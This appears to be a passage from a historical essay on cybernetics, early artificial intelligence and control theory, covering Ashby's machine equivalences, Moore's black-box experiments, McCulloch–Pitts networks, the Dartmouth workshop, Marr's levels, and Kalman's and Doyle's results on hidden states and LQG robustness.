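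Ashby called such machines isomorphic. Each state of one corresponds to exactly one state of the other, and corresponding states always lead to corresponding states. Here the wheel's angle corresponds to the charge, and its speed to the current. The example justifies ignoring material because both machines go through matching states in the same order. But Ashby warned that an isomorphism may hold only over a certain range. A large enough twist will bend the spring permanently, and a high enough voltage will destroy the capacitor. These limits depend on what each machine is made of.

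Isomorphic machines can also have different connections inside. Suppose two variables follow the rules

next x = 0.5x + 0.25y

next y = 0.25x + 0.5y.

Each affects the other. Now let s be their sum and d their difference. The same rules give

next s = 0.75s

next d = 0.25d,

and neither of these affects the other. A machine with two separate parts could therefore imitate a machine with two interacting ones, provided that something at the output converted s and d back into x and y. Ashby gives a more complicated example and acknowledges that the diagram of connections changes greatly. The difference would matter to anyone who wanted to stop x from affecting y, because in the second machine there is no connection to cut.

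Most practical models are simpler than the things they represent. Ashby calls a simpler machine a homomorphism of a more complex one if merging some of the complex machine's states produces the simpler machine. Take a machine with five states in which a leads to e, c leads to a, d leads to b, and b and e do not change. An observer who cannot tell a from d, or b from e, can still predict its behavior, because a and d both lead to the merged pair of b and e. An observer who cannot tell a, b and c apart cannot predict it, because a leads out of that group while b and c lead to states within it.

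Ashby thus had an exact condition for leaving out details, which was that the remaining states must still determine what happens next. Engineers can treat a girder as a unit and ignore its atoms because girders meet this condition under ordinary loads. A general argument about machines cannot settle whether a brain meets it when an observer ignores the cells, because that depends on facts about brains.

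### Experiments on machines with hidden states

Even a complete record of inputs and outputs fits more than one mechanism. Ashby cites Claude Shannon's proof that indefinitely many networks can produce any given behaviour of a relay circuit. Suppose current should flow only when relays X and Y are both on. One network puts a contact of X and a contact of Y in series. Another replaces the contact of Y with two contacts side by side, one that closes when Y is on and one that closes when X is off. The extra contact doesn't change the circuit's behaviour, because when X is off the first contact blocks the current. But the difference would matter to a mechanic deciding whether to repair a device such as a bomb-sight, because if the extra contact sticks closed, the second network conducts whenever X is on.

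The mathematician Edward Moore worked out in general how much such experiments can reveal, and published the results in 1956 as "Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines". He considered machines with a finite number of states, where each state produces a visible output. The two small examples below each have a button and a lamp, and both start in state 1.

| Machine | State | Lamp | State after a press |
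|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | dark | 2 |
| A | 2 | lit | 1 |
| B | 1 | dark | 2 |
| B | 2 | lit | 3 |
| B | 3 | dark | 4 |
| B | 4 | lit | 1 |

In both machines the lamp is lit after an odd number of presses and dark after an even number. Someone who has only the button and the lamp can't tell the machines apart, although machine B cycles through four states and machine A through only two. If an engineer connects a bell to state 4 of machine B, it will ring on every fourth press, starting with the third. Machine A can't ring a bell this way because each of its states recurs every second press.

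Ashby had written that studying a black box identifies its mechanism "up to an isomorphism". Machines A and B are not isomorphic, because A has two states and B has four. His claim holds if the dials show the whole state of the box, but the lamp shows only part of it. Merging state 1 with 3 and state 2 with 4 turns machine B into machine A, so A is a homomorphism of B.

Moore proved that any machine that can get from any of its states to any other has exactly one smallest equivalent, ignoring the names of states, that no experiment can distinguish from it. Experiments can at best identify that smallest machine. They cannot show whether the box contains it or a larger machine with the same responses.

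To reach even this limit, an experimenter must know something about what is inside. If the experimenter knows that two machines have m and n states, a suitable sequence of at most m + n − 1 inputs will reveal any difference in their responses. For machines A and B that is five presses. Without a known maximum number of states, no finite experiment is enough. A box might behave like machine A until someone entered a particular sequence of 20 presses and pauses. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, such sequences, and a box with more states could require a longer one.

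Ashby built a device with two switches and two lamps to teach this lesson. Xu and Bacon, in *The Ashby Box as Situated Object within Context*, describe it as a demonstration of how little one can safely infer from past experience. In 2018 and 2019, Thomas Fischer and Andrei Cretu built two replicas from period parts, including a rotor from an Enigma cipher machine, although they knew little about the original's internal workings. Fischer and Hengjie Li later made a hand-held version with a microcontroller. They designed it to give the user the same experience, whatever Ashby's wiring may have been.

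A test may also destroy the information it was meant to find. Moore proved this with a four-state machine like the one below, which has two buttons.

| State | Lamp | After button 0 | After button 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dark | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | dark | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | dark | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | lit | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the lamp is dark and an experimenter who knows this table wants to find out whether the machine is in state 1, 2 or 3. Button 0 sends both state 1 and state 3 to state 4, so no later test can tell which of the two the machine started in. Button 1 likewise sends states 1 and 2 to a single state. Whichever button the experimenter presses first, it may then be impossible to determine the starting state. With two copies of the machine in the same state, the experimenter could press a different button on each and work out the answer.

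Hidden states also affect how people describe behaviour. Ashby imagines visiting a friend whose dog runs to a corner and cringes when a car goes past. The friend explains that a car ran over the dog six months ago. Ashby concludes that "memory" is partly a relation between a system and an observer, who refers to the past because he cannot see the dog's present brain. He is right that someone who could see everything relevant in the brain would not need to know about the accident to predict the cringe. But the accident left a trace in the dog whether or not anyone can observe it.

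### Networks of idealised neurons

In 1943 McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts showed how nerve cells could carry out logical operations. A colleague who helped draw the figures for their paper recalls in *Warren and Walter* that they wanted to understand how the brain could be the mechanism of mental processes. At each tick of a clock, their idealised neuron fires if enough of the neurons that excite it fired at the previous tick and none of those that inhibit it did; otherwise it stays silent.

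Suppose a neuron E should fire only when exactly one of two neurons, A and B, has fired. One network uses a neuron C that A excites and B inhibits, and a neuron D that B excites and A inhibits. Either C or D can make E fire. In another network, C fires if at least one of A and B does, and D fires only if both do. C excites E, and D inhibits it. Both networks give the right answer two ticks later.

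McCulloch and Pitts proved that networks exist for a very large class of behaviours, including every finite table of inputs and outputs. Piccinini (2004) corrects a common belief that they showed such networks could compute anything a Turing machine can. A Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer, has an unlimited tape for storing its work, whereas a network of ten neurons has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. No finite network can check whether the brackets match in expressions of every length, because an expression can have more open brackets than the network can count.

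John von Neumann admired the theorem and used idealised neurons to describe the parts of a new computer in 1945, but it troubled him as a theory of the brain. In November 1946 he wrote to Wiener that, once one had absorbed the work of Turing, Pitts and McCulloch, "the situation is rather worse than better than before". The theorem was so general that it gave no way to test the model against a real nervous system. If for any exactly specified behaviour there is some network that produces it, then observing the behaviour does not show that the brain contains that network. The two networks for A and B are a small example of this problem.

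Von Neumann also thought the available experiments were far too crude. He compared studying the brain with the neurological methods of the time to studying ENIAC, an early electronic computer, with a fire hose. He recommended starting with viruses, which he hoped were simple enough for scientists to find every "nut and bolt". He guessed that a locomotive, which people could understand, might have tens of thousands of parts. His approach was almost the reverse of the method Wiener had helped propose three years earlier.

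In a 1948 lecture, "The General and Logical Theory of Automata", von Neumann pointed out that a triangle is easy to define, but that people also recognise triangles with curved sides, badly drawn ones and ones that are only hinted at. He argued that a full description of what they recognise might be longer than a description of the connections in the visual part of the brain. He thought some behaviour was too complex to describe and so recommended studying the parts, whereas Ashby recommended studying the behaviour of systems that were too complex to take apart.

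### What Ashby can answer

Ashby answered the demand for complete detail with an example from astronomy. An astronomer studying a cluster of 20,000 stars wants to know whether the cluster will contract into a ball or spread into a disc, not the paths of all the stars, which would fill many volumes. A psychologist may likewise be able to answer a useful question about a brain without a map of its cells. For this to work, the variables the psychologist keeps must be enough to predict one another, which is the condition for a homomorphism.

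The networks' generality is also less of a problem for someone who only wants to show that some mechanism can do a thing, just as Ashby had used the homeostat to show that a machine could adapt.

Ashby could also apply his method to smaller boxes. He argues that a whole made of black boxes has no unpredictable "emergent" properties if an observer has studied each box completely and knows how they are coupled. In principle, a physiologist could treat each neuron as a black box and predict what the brain will do. But the physiologist would also have to study how the neurons are coupled, which is the internal organisation von Neumann wanted studied.

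Ashby cannot give the same reply when asked which mechanism a particular brain uses, and his own purpose made that question hard to avoid. He wrote in his preface that the book's aim throughout was to clarify how to restore normal function to a sick organism as complex as a human patient. Two mechanisms that behave alike when working properly may fail differently and need different treatment, as the two relay networks do when a contact sticks.

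### A claim on every field

A science without materials also had strategic appeal. In *How to Be Universal*, Bowker (1993) examines how cyberneticians between 1943 and 1970 claimed, to varying degrees, to be producing a new universal science, and the rhetoric they used to support the claim. Sociologists of science use the term "obligatory passage point" for a position that others must go through to get what they want, such as a laboratory with the only accepted test for a disease. Bowker describes the strategy of cybernetics as a complement to this, a "distributed passage point". The term suggests a science that gained influence by being useful in many places at once.

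In his first chapter, Ashby declares that cybernetics has "its own foundations" and that its truths do not depend on any other science. A cybernetician who accepted this could speak to physiologists about nerves and to economists about trade without first becoming an expert in either field. Galison reports that computer scientists, economists, anthropologists and physiologists all took up Wiener's programme. It also became a major subject for the Institute for the Unity of Science. The physicist and philosopher Philipp Frank founded the institute after the war, and its topics included even religion.

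Such a motive does not make Ashby's arguments wrong, because the spring and the circuit obey the same equation regardless of who benefits. But it may help explain why cyberneticians so often went from ignoring material to ignoring internal organisation, although the arguments for the first do not establish the second. Anatomists and economists knew far more than any newcomer about how the parts of their subjects were arranged. If that arrangement mattered, the newcomer would have had to learn it from them.

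## 1955–1985: Artificial intelligence breaks away from cybernetics

In July 1956 Ashby described his new book and his homeostat to a small group at a summer workshop on "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. John McCarthy, a young mathematician at the college, had used that phrase in the funding proposal a year earlier, partly to keep his project separate from cybernetics.

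### A name to escape cybernetics

McCarthy explained his choice of name several times, always decades later. His plainest explanation is in his late-1980s review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that he had wanted to escape association with cybernetics, whose "concentration on analog feedback seemed misguided", and to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

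McCarthy was also disappointed with *Automata Studies*, a volume of papers he and Claude Shannon had been collecting since 1952. McCarthy (1987) recalled that Shannon wanted a modest title that didn't suggest machine intelligence, and that many of the papers seemed pedestrian. For the workshop, McCarthy chose a name that made the subject clear, "artificial intelligence."

Three leading cyberneticians, Ashby, Warren McCulloch and Julian Bigelow, still came to Dartmouth. They are on the attendance list that Grace Solomonoff reconstructs from participants' notes in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*. Donald MacKay, a British information theorist, had planned to come but did not, and Wiener is not on the list.

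In their notes, Ashby's listeners listed two weaknesses of the homeostat that he had already admitted in print: it did not remember old solutions, and its search time grew steeply. McCarthy thought that speeding up the search was the only real problem. According to the notes, Ashby agreed but had fewer ideas about how to do it. He wanted to start slowly, as evolution had, while McCarthy wanted the group to work on chess, but the notes mention no quarrel. They never settled on a common project, though Mitchell, in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, credits the meeting with distinguishing the new field from its neighbours.

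McCarthy's complaint about analogue feedback applies to only part of cybernetics. An analogue machine, such as the homeostat, represents one quantity by another that varies continuously. But the idealised neurons of McCulloch and Pitts are digital, because each one either fires or does not.

### Programs instead of machines

McCarthy identified a better dividing line in the same review. The Dartmouth meeting, he wrote, was the first to publicly emphasize programming computers, rather than building special machines, as the way to artificial intelligence. He thought that Wiener, McCulloch, Ashby, MacKay and even von Neumann had not seen it that way. Alan Turing did see it that way, and he had urged Ashby to simulate the homeostat instead of building it.

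Neither side cared what a machine was made of. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), McCarthy relates intelligence to the ability to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism does them. Ashby could have agreed with that. An idea McCarthy abandoned as a young man shows where the two differed. He had thought of representing a brain and its environment as finite automata, machines with a fixed list of states like the ones Edward Moore studied. Von Neumann told him to write it up, but McCarthy decided it was a bad idea because the structure of such an automaton could not represent knowledge.

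The automaton model seems to have lacked a way to represent individual facts separately. Suppose a machine has to keep track of twenty independent yes-or-no facts, one of which is whether a certain door is locked. An automaton needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states, one for each combination. The door is locked in half of those states, but the automaton's table doesn't show which half, because it lists only which state follows which. A program can store the same information as twenty sentences, and can look up or change one without changing the others.

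The automaton and the program may behave identically, but they differ in internal organisation. That organisation became the subject of symbolic AI, the tradition that grew out of the work of McCarthy, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Its researchers cared about the program's steps and its representations, the structures inside it that stand for things such as a locked door or a position in chess. Like Ashby, they did not care whether the computer contained valves or transistors.

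### Nails and proofs

Symbolic AI kept the cybernetic idea of reducing the gap between the present state and the goal, but it changed what a machine compares. A thermostat subtracts one number from another. In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, the American psychologists Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960) tried to build more complicated behaviour from a similar unit, which they called TOTE, for test, operate, test, exit. They were reacting against behaviourists, who had little interest in what happens between stimulus and response.

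Their example was hammering a nail. The carpenter tests whether the head sticks up, strikes if it does, and repeats this until the head is flush with the wood. The "operate" step contains smaller units, one for lifting the hammer and one for bringing it down. The exit matters because it lets the carpenter go on to the next step of a plan, whereas a thermostat never finishes. Miller and his colleagues therefore let the arrows in their diagrams represent control, meaning which instruction comes next, as well as energy or information.

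Newell and Simon, with the programmer J. C. Shaw, went further in the late 1950s with a program called the General Problem Solver. Suppose its task is to turn

R and (if not P, then Q)

into

(Q or P) and R

using only the permitted rules of logic. The program compares the two expressions and finds R on the wrong side. A table links each kind of difference with rules that may reduce it, and a rule for changing the order gives

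(if not P, then Q) and R.

Now the bracket contains "if … then" where the goal has "or". Another rule replaces "if not A, then B" with "A or B", which gives

(P or Q) and R,

and one more change of order completes the proof. A thermostat's error is a single number, but a count of misplaced symbols would not have told the program which rule to use.

If a useful step is not yet possible, the program sets a sub-goal of making it possible. In one puzzle, a monkey wants bananas that hang out of reach. The program's solution sends the monkey to fetch a box, even if that takes it further from the bananas. An ordinary thermostat cannot let a room cool now to warm it better later.

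| | Thermostat | TOTE unit | General Problem Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Two temperatures | A situation and a condition | Two structured descriptions |
| Response to a gap | Changes the heat | Repeats an operation | Picks a rule for that kind of difference, or sets a sub-goal |
| When the gap closes | Goes on comparing | Passes control to the next step | Stops, with a list of the steps |

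Newell and Simon tested their programs' steps as well as their results. At Dartmouth they presented an earlier program, the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems. McCarthy recalls in *The Dartmouth Workshop* that they compared its output with records of students who manipulated strings of symbols by the same rules without having to understand the logic. If two programs find the same proof but only one makes the students' detours, that one is the better theory of the students. Comparing steps rules out some mechanisms, but more than one may remain. Recorded steps are only more frequent outputs, so Moore's argument that different machines can give the same outputs applies to them too.

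### Keeping organisation without material

In the 1960s, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam developed a theory of mind along these lines, which philosophers call functionalism. He proposed that pain is a state defined by its role in a creature's organisation. Injury tends to cause it, it tends to produce attempts to escape, and it interacts with other states, such as the wish to look brave. On this view, a human and an octopus could both be in pain although their brains have little in common physically.

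Putnam's account of pain ignores what a system is made of, as the 1943 article by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had done. But Putnam did not define pain by behaviour. He imagined "super-spartans" who have trained themselves to show no sign of pain, and held that they would still feel it. Someone who recorded only their inputs and outputs would wrongly conclude that they felt none.

Ned Block and Jerry Fodor objected in 1972 that Putnam's standard was too strict. If a creature's whole table of states defines its pain, then two people whose tables differ in any entry cannot both be in pain. Functionalists therefore have to decide which differences in organisation to ignore. The octopus example does not help with this decision, because it supports ignoring only differences in material.

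Simon reached a similar position from engineering. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) he described a designed object as an interface between an inner environment, the object's own substance and organisation, and the outer environment in which it works. If a ship's clock keeps good time in rough seas, a sailor can predict its reading without knowing its mechanism. Simon's best-known illustration is an ant whose path across a beach is crooked mainly because the beach is uneven.

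Simon's view so far is close to Ashby's, but he added that a system's inner environment shows in its behaviour when the system reaches the limits of its ability to adapt. People, for example, can keep only a handful of unfamiliar items in mind at once, and this limit shapes how they solve problems, whatever their goals. He thought the organisation of a computer's components mattered a great deal and their physics hardly at all.

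David Marr, a British neuroscientist at MIT, separated the questions more clearly in *Vision* (1982). His example was a cash register, and the table adds the heated room as a second example.

| Marr's level | Cash register | Heated room |
|---|---|---|
| Computational theory: what the system computes, and why | Addition, because the order of the purchases should not change the bill | Keeping the room at 20 degrees in changing weather |
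| Representation and algorithm: in what form, and by what steps | Arabic numerals, added from the right with carrying | A thermometer in the room and a correction for its error, or a thermometer in the street and a calculated power |
| Hardware implementation: what carries out the steps | Cogs or transistors | Alcohol and mercury, or iron and lead |

Marr used "implementation" to mean only the hardware. If the word also includes internal organisation, it covers the lower two of his levels. He held that the levels constrain one another only loosely, since several algorithms can carry out the same computation, and several kinds of hardware can run the same algorithm. He also defended the top level against scientists who recorded from single nerve cells, saying that trying to understand perception from neurons alone was like trying to understand a bird's flight from its feathers.

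"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) belongs on Marr's top level but covers only part of it, because it classifies behaviour by goals without describing what a system must compute to reach them. It also leaves out Marr's two lower levels, the algorithm and the physical implementation, without distinguishing between them.

Other work in cybernetics belongs at the lower levels. The tables of states in Ashby's 1956 book describe something close to an algorithm. His calculations of search time belong entirely to the middle level, because they compare methods of reaching the same adapted state. The networks of McCulloch and Pitts combine an algorithm with a simplified picture of the hardware. Cyberneticians thus studied internal organisation whenever they built or analysed a particular machine, but tended to leave it out when they made claims about machines in general.

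### Why cybernetics declined

By the 1970s few American scientists called themselves cyberneticians. One explanation is that AI received military funding. McCarthy credits much of AI's good fortune to the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who argued around 1960 that the military was building large command systems without supporting the science behind them. ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, gave him an office and a budget, and AI researchers no longer had to win over committees of physicists and biologists. Wiener, meanwhile, had refused military work since soon after World War II and was warning the public about automation.

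But Licklider had taken part in a Macy conference, where he cut short a heated argument about the word "digital", and military and intelligence agencies also paid attention to cybernetics. According to a review of recent histories in the Los Angeles Review of Books, the CIA organised the American Society for Cybernetics, partly because the Soviet Union had taken up the subject. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required military-funded research to have a direct military purpose. The amendment hurt the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, a centre of cybernetics that relied heavily on military grants and closed in the mid-1970s. Grace Solomonoff notes that it also hurt civilian computer research. Funding helps explain why AI grew so much faster after 1960, but McCarthy had turned away from cybernetics before the money arrived.

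A personal quarrel also did cybernetics some damage. Around the end of 1951 Wiener broke off all relations with McCulloch and Pitts without telling them why. His biographers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman blame a false story his wife told him about the group's conduct towards their daughter. The break separated the best-known cybernetician from the people who knew most about the brain. It had little effect on Ashby and Grey Walter, who were working in England. Nor does it explain Wiener's lack of influence on Marvin Minsky, one of the organisers at Dartmouth, which Minsky told McCarthy was due to his disagreement with Wiener's ideas.

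The historian Ronald Kline, in *The Cybernetics Moment*, suggests that cybernetics declined partly because its ideas spread so successfully. Words such as "feedback" and "information" passed into everyday speech, and researchers in many disciplines could use them without joining a new one. The subject's links with science fiction and the counterculture also put some scholars off. L. Ron Hubbard, for example, drew on it for Scientology. Kline's explanation fits well with Ashby's ambition to give every field a common vocabulary. Once each field had learned the words, cybernetics had little left to offer unless it also had problems of its own.

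Malapi-Nelson argues that the cause lay within the theory itself. In his view, the cyberneticians held both that a machine need not be material and that a built machine embodies a theory, and their best thinkers exposed the tension between these ideas. Ashby broadened the notion of a machine to cover learning and adaptation, and von Neumann, dissatisfied with networks of idealised neurons as a model of the brain, moved towards an abstract theory of automata. If any system that follows definite rules counts as a machine, it is hard to say what building a homeostat from magnets and water adds to the equations that describe it.

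The tension is real, but it can't have caused the decline of cybernetics by itself, because symbolic AI was just as indifferent to material and flourished. AI researchers could study the program instead. Cyberneticians who had set aside internal organisation as well as material had much less to investigate once they had shown that a machine could pursue a goal. This difference, together with ARPA's money and the dispersal that Kline describes, explains the decline better than a defect in the idea of a machine does.

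### Performance, observers and thinking

In *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010), Andrew Pickering presents the British cyberneticians as practising a science of performance, and rejects the assumption that cybernetics was a poor first attempt at AI. They saw the brain primarily as an organ for acting in a world that nobody can fully know in advance, and only secondarily for representing it. Walter's tortoise found a lamp without a map of the room. The management theorist Stafford Beer fed iron filings to water fleas so that magnets could influence them, hoping that a pond might one day regulate a factory.

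Beer's experiments with pond life failed, but Pickering's view has better evidence. The interviewer in McCarthy's oral history remarked that McCarthy's abandoned automaton sounded like the work of Rodney Brooks, who from the mid-1980s built mobile robots controlled by simple finite-state machines, with no central model of their surroundings. These robots can move around a cluttered room, but they do not prove theorems. A theory of performance has to explain why some tasks seem to need representations and others do not.

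Heinz von Foerster's laboratory in Illinois became the home of second-order cybernetics, which counts the observer as part of the system. A family therapist who describes a quarrel as a feedback loop, for example, also takes part in it, because the family reacts to being described. Gregory Bateson and the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed related ideas. Techgnosis' *Mind and Philosophy* dates the height of these ideas' influence to the 1960s and 1970s. Second-order cybernetics makes the observer's role explicit, but it does not by itself reveal what is inside a black box. Ashby had already noticed that role when he wrote that memory depends partly on what an observer can see.

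The German philosopher Anna-Verena Nosthoff has a different complaint, reported in Deutschlandfunk Kultur's *Wie unser Verhalten gesteuert wird*: cybernetics reduces behaviour to visible reactions and leaves out perception, thinking and reflection. She argues that social media companies apply the same method when they use past clicks to predict and steer future ones. Many users know that these platforms can be addictive but find them hard to leave, and a record of clicks does not distinguish these users from contented ones.

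Her criticism is fair to the 1943 article and to a company that cares only about the next click, but less fair to the tradition as a whole. William Powers built his theory on perception, and Ashby devoted much of his work to hidden states. Newell and Simon studied thinking and still described it as reducing the gap between a state and a goal.

### Wiener's agenda under McCarthy's name

*On AI vs/as cybernetics* quotes Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, who in 2018 described "an interesting reversal". Jordan argued that Wiener's programme, with its ties to statistics, pattern recognition, information theory, control theory and operations research, had come to dominate, although the field kept the name "artificial intelligence" from McCarthy, who had emphasised logic. He expected the balance to shift again.

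Today's language models are networks of simple units, distantly descended from the model neurons of McCulloch and Pitts. In the main stage of training, a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a procedure measures the error and slightly adjusts billions of numbers in the model to reduce it. This is negative feedback applied to a statistical predictor, and it resembles Wiener's work on predicting the paths of aircraft far more than McCarthy's plan to write down common knowledge in logical sentences.

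Other features come from McCarthy's side. The networks run as programs on general-purpose digital computers and predict symbols. An AI agent that writes code, tests it, corrects it and stops when the test succeeds follows the pattern described by Miller, Galanter and Pribram. Control theory has had less influence, since nobody can prove that a language model is stable the way Maxwell could prove that a governor was.

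Jordan's two camps were also less separate at the start than his remark implies. Simon worked in both AI and operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation. *McCorduck's Machines Who Think after Twenty-Five Years* (Mirowski, 2003) quotes him recalling that people applied the tools of both fields side by side to management problems, and that the fields separated only after about 1960.

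Statistical prediction had an advocate at Dartmouth too. Ray Solomonoff, who had told a girlfriend in 1950 that his chief interest was cybernetics, was one of the three people who stayed for the whole workshop. He asked McCarthy how to extrapolate a long sequence of symbols describing events in the real world. McCarthy distrusted probability because he expected the search to become too large. But the next day he suggested imagining a computer in an old house that had printed the whole sequence so far, and asked whether one wouldn't bet on the next symbol it printed. Solomonoff developed this into a theory of prediction that gives the most weight to the shortest programs able to produce the sequence. Language models now extrapolate sequences of symbols too.

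## 1957 to today: Control theory and the return of implementation

Control theory also moved away from cybernetics, but towards mathematics rather than programs. From the late 1950s, engineers used computers to find "optimal" controllers, as Bernhardsson and Åström recount in *Control System Design*. The method suited aircraft and spacecraft because engineers often had good equations for them. Cyberneticians also wanted to cover brains and societies, for which nobody had such equations. Control theorists kept to systems they could describe with equations, which allowed them to prove theorems. NASA still filed a doctoral thesis on adaptive control, Rohrs (1982), under "Cybernetics".

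### A goal as a quantity to minimise

An engineer steering a boat wants to keep it close to its course but also to use the rudder as little as possible. A cost function settles the conflict between these aims by assigning a number to every possible sequence of events. The goal is then to minimize that number.

Suppose the boat is x metres off its line and the helmsman can shift it sideways by u metres each minute:

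next x = x + u.

Charge x² for each minute's error and 2u² for each correction, and add up the charges over the whole future. In *Dynamic Programming* (1957) the American mathematician Richard Bellman solved such problems with one observation. Whatever the first correction is, the later ones must be the best possible from the position it leads to. If V(x) is the lowest total cost starting from x, then

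V(x) = the smallest value, over all u, of x² + 2u² + V(x + u).

If V(x) = px², the best correction is u = −px/(2 + p). Substituting this into the equation gives p² − p − 2 = 0, so p = 2 and u = −x/2. A boat 4 metres off its line moves to 2 metres, then 1, then 0.5, and so on. The total cost is 32, compared with 48 for returning to the line in a single step.

The engineer chose the penalty on effort but did not specify negative feedback. The calculation showed that negative feedback was the rule with the lowest total penalty, and it also gave the strength of the correction. If the penalty on each correction is 6u², the best rule removes a third of the error each minute, and at 12u² it removes a quarter.

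Bellman's method requires the value of V for every situation the plant can be in. If six variables describe the plant and each can take 100 values, a table of V has 10¹² entries. Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality. In Moscow, Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues found the maximum principle, a condition the input must meet at each moment if a path is to be optimal. It avoids the table because it applies to a single path at a time. For example, a cart might have to travel 100 metres and stop there as soon as possible, when it can speed up or slow down by at most 1 metre per second each second. The principle requires full acceleration and then full braking, so the cart speeds up for 10 seconds over the first 50 metres and brakes for 10 seconds over the last 50.

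### State

The helmsman's rule uses only the boat's present position, which is enough because the past affects what happens next only through that position. A cart's state consists of both its position and its speed, since a moving cart and a stationary one at the same spot have different futures. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) describes a state as the least information about the past needed to predict the past's effect on the future.

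Rudolf Kalman, a Hungarian-born American engineer, made the state central to control theory in 1960. One of his papers that year introduced the Kalman filter, a method for estimating a state from noisy measurements. The filter predicts the next measurement from a model of the plant, compares the prediction with the actual one, and corrects its estimate by a fraction of the difference. Unlike Wiener's statistical predictor, it requires equations that describe how the state changes.

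Kalman also introduced two properties of a plant, controllability and observability. A plant is controllable if some input can bring it from any state to any other in a finite time. It is observable if a record of its inputs and outputs over a finite time is enough to work out its state. A cart with only a speedometer is not observable, because the same readings fit any starting position.

Controllability determines how much feedback can achieve. Kalman reports that feedback from the whole state of a linear system can give the roots in Maxwell's stability test any values the designer chooses if and only if the system is completely controllable.

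### What the outside view misses

Engineers before Kalman usually described a plant by its transfer function, which leaves out the state. In this notation the letter s stands for taking a rate of change. A box with the transfer function 1/(s + 1) obeys

rate of y = −y + u,

so its output y dies away when the input u stops. Now consider

(s − 1) / ((s − 1)(s + 1)).

Cancelling the common factor gives 1/(s + 1) again, but it does not remove anything from the machine. One machine with this transfer function has two stages:

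rate of x = x + u

rate of y = −y + (rate of x − x).

With no input, x grows as e^t. The second stage takes the rate of change of x and subtracts x, which leaves exactly u. So x drops out, and y obeys the same equation as before. If x starts at 0.001 and the input stays at zero, x reaches about 22 after 10 seconds and 485,000 after 20, while y doesn't change. As long as the equations hold, no experiment with u and y can reveal the growth.

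If the stages are in the opposite order, the growing quantity appears in the output but the input cannot influence it. A machine that starts exactly at rest still behaves like 1/(s + 1). After even the slightest internal disturbance, its output grows without limit and no input can stop it. Kalman complained that some popular design methods relied on such cancellations. In his view, they only removed the troublesome part of the plant from the formula, without bringing the plant under better control.

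He proved that every linear system divides into four parts, some of which may be empty.

| Part | Can the input affect it? | Can it affect the output? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | No |
| D | No | Yes |

Experiments that start from rest identify only part B, and only up to a change of coordinates, such as replacing two variables with their sum and difference. In *Controllability and Observability*, Friedland gives an example with four variables, one in each part, that looks from outside like 1/(s + 1). Kalman pointed out that Moore's theorem about the smallest equivalent automaton states the same abstract fact for machines with a finite number of states.

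Neither theorem depends on what the machine is made of. The missing information is about how the machine is organised internally, and testing for controllability and observability requires its internal equations. One of Kalman's examples is an electrical box that contains a coil and a capacitor, which can store energy, but responds from rest exactly like a one-ohm resistor.

Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, blamed many inaccurate stability analyses on the neglect of hidden modes. Kalman described an analogue computer whose circuit contains a hidden unstable part. Noise in the components sets it off, and nobody notices until a voltage leaves the computer's working range. The hidden state then becomes visible because real components have limits that the linear equations leave out.

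Measuring at intervals can also hide a state. A controller that reads a sensor once a second will miss an oscillation with a period of one second, because every reading falls at the same point in the cycle. Kalman reported that two systems whose constants change with time can respond identically, with no redundant part in either, even though one is stable and the other unstable.

### Optimal control with an estimated state

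Optimal control can have the useful side effect of making a system tolerate corrections that are weaker or stronger than intended. If the plant moves continuously, its whole state is measurable, its equations are linear, and the controller minimizes a sum of squares, the loop usually stays stable as long as the corrections act with at least half their intended strength. Bernhardsson and Åström list this tolerance among the method's attractions.

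Engineers usually cannot measure the whole state, so they apply the optimal rule to an estimate from a Kalman filter. This is called LQG control, for linear equations, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), by the American control theorist John Doyle, showed that LQG control does not guarantee any tolerance of errors in the model.

Doyle proved this with a plant that has two state variables:

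rate of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + noise

rate of x₂ = x₂ + m × u + noise.

The controller receives a noisy measurement of x₁. The number m is the strength with which the input really acts, and the designer has assumed that m = 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², and σ is the strength of the noise in the plant. Tu (2017), in *no gain margins lqg*, works through the same example. The optimal controller and filter have strengths

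f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ),

and the loop cannot be stable if m reaches 1 + 1/(df).

With q = σ = 1, both strengths are 4.24 and the limit is 1.056. An actuator 6% stronger than the designer assumed makes the system unstable, and so does one about 8% weaker. With direct measurements of both variables, the same optimal rule would keep the system stable for any m above 0.47. Without them, and with q = σ = 10,000, an actuator 0.01% stronger than assumed makes the system unstable. Engineers had often thought that large values of q and σ made a design less sensitive to errors.

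The plant itself does not require such precision. A controller that applies

u = −(9 × measurement + 6 × rate of change of measurement)

keeps it stable for every m above 1/3. The price is a violent reaction to noise in the measurement, which the optimal design avoids. Doyle's controller is optimal for the noise and the plant in its equations, and nothing in its cost function charges for being wrong about m.

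The material matters because a worn motor or a warm amplifier can change m, but how much harm the change does depends on the controller's organisation. The filter uses m = 1 to predict the effect of each correction. If m is different, the filter's estimates are wrong, and later corrections can make the errors worse. Doyle suggested designing the filter as though the plant had extra noise, which makes the filter rely less on its model.

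### Controllers that adjust themselves

An adaptive controller changes its own gains while it runs. Ashby's homeostat did so by trying settings from a random table, but engineers of the 1970s used rules that changed each gain gradually. By 1980 they had proved several of these rules stable for plants with unknown constants. The proofs assumed that the designer knew how complicated the plant was, in particular how many roots it had.

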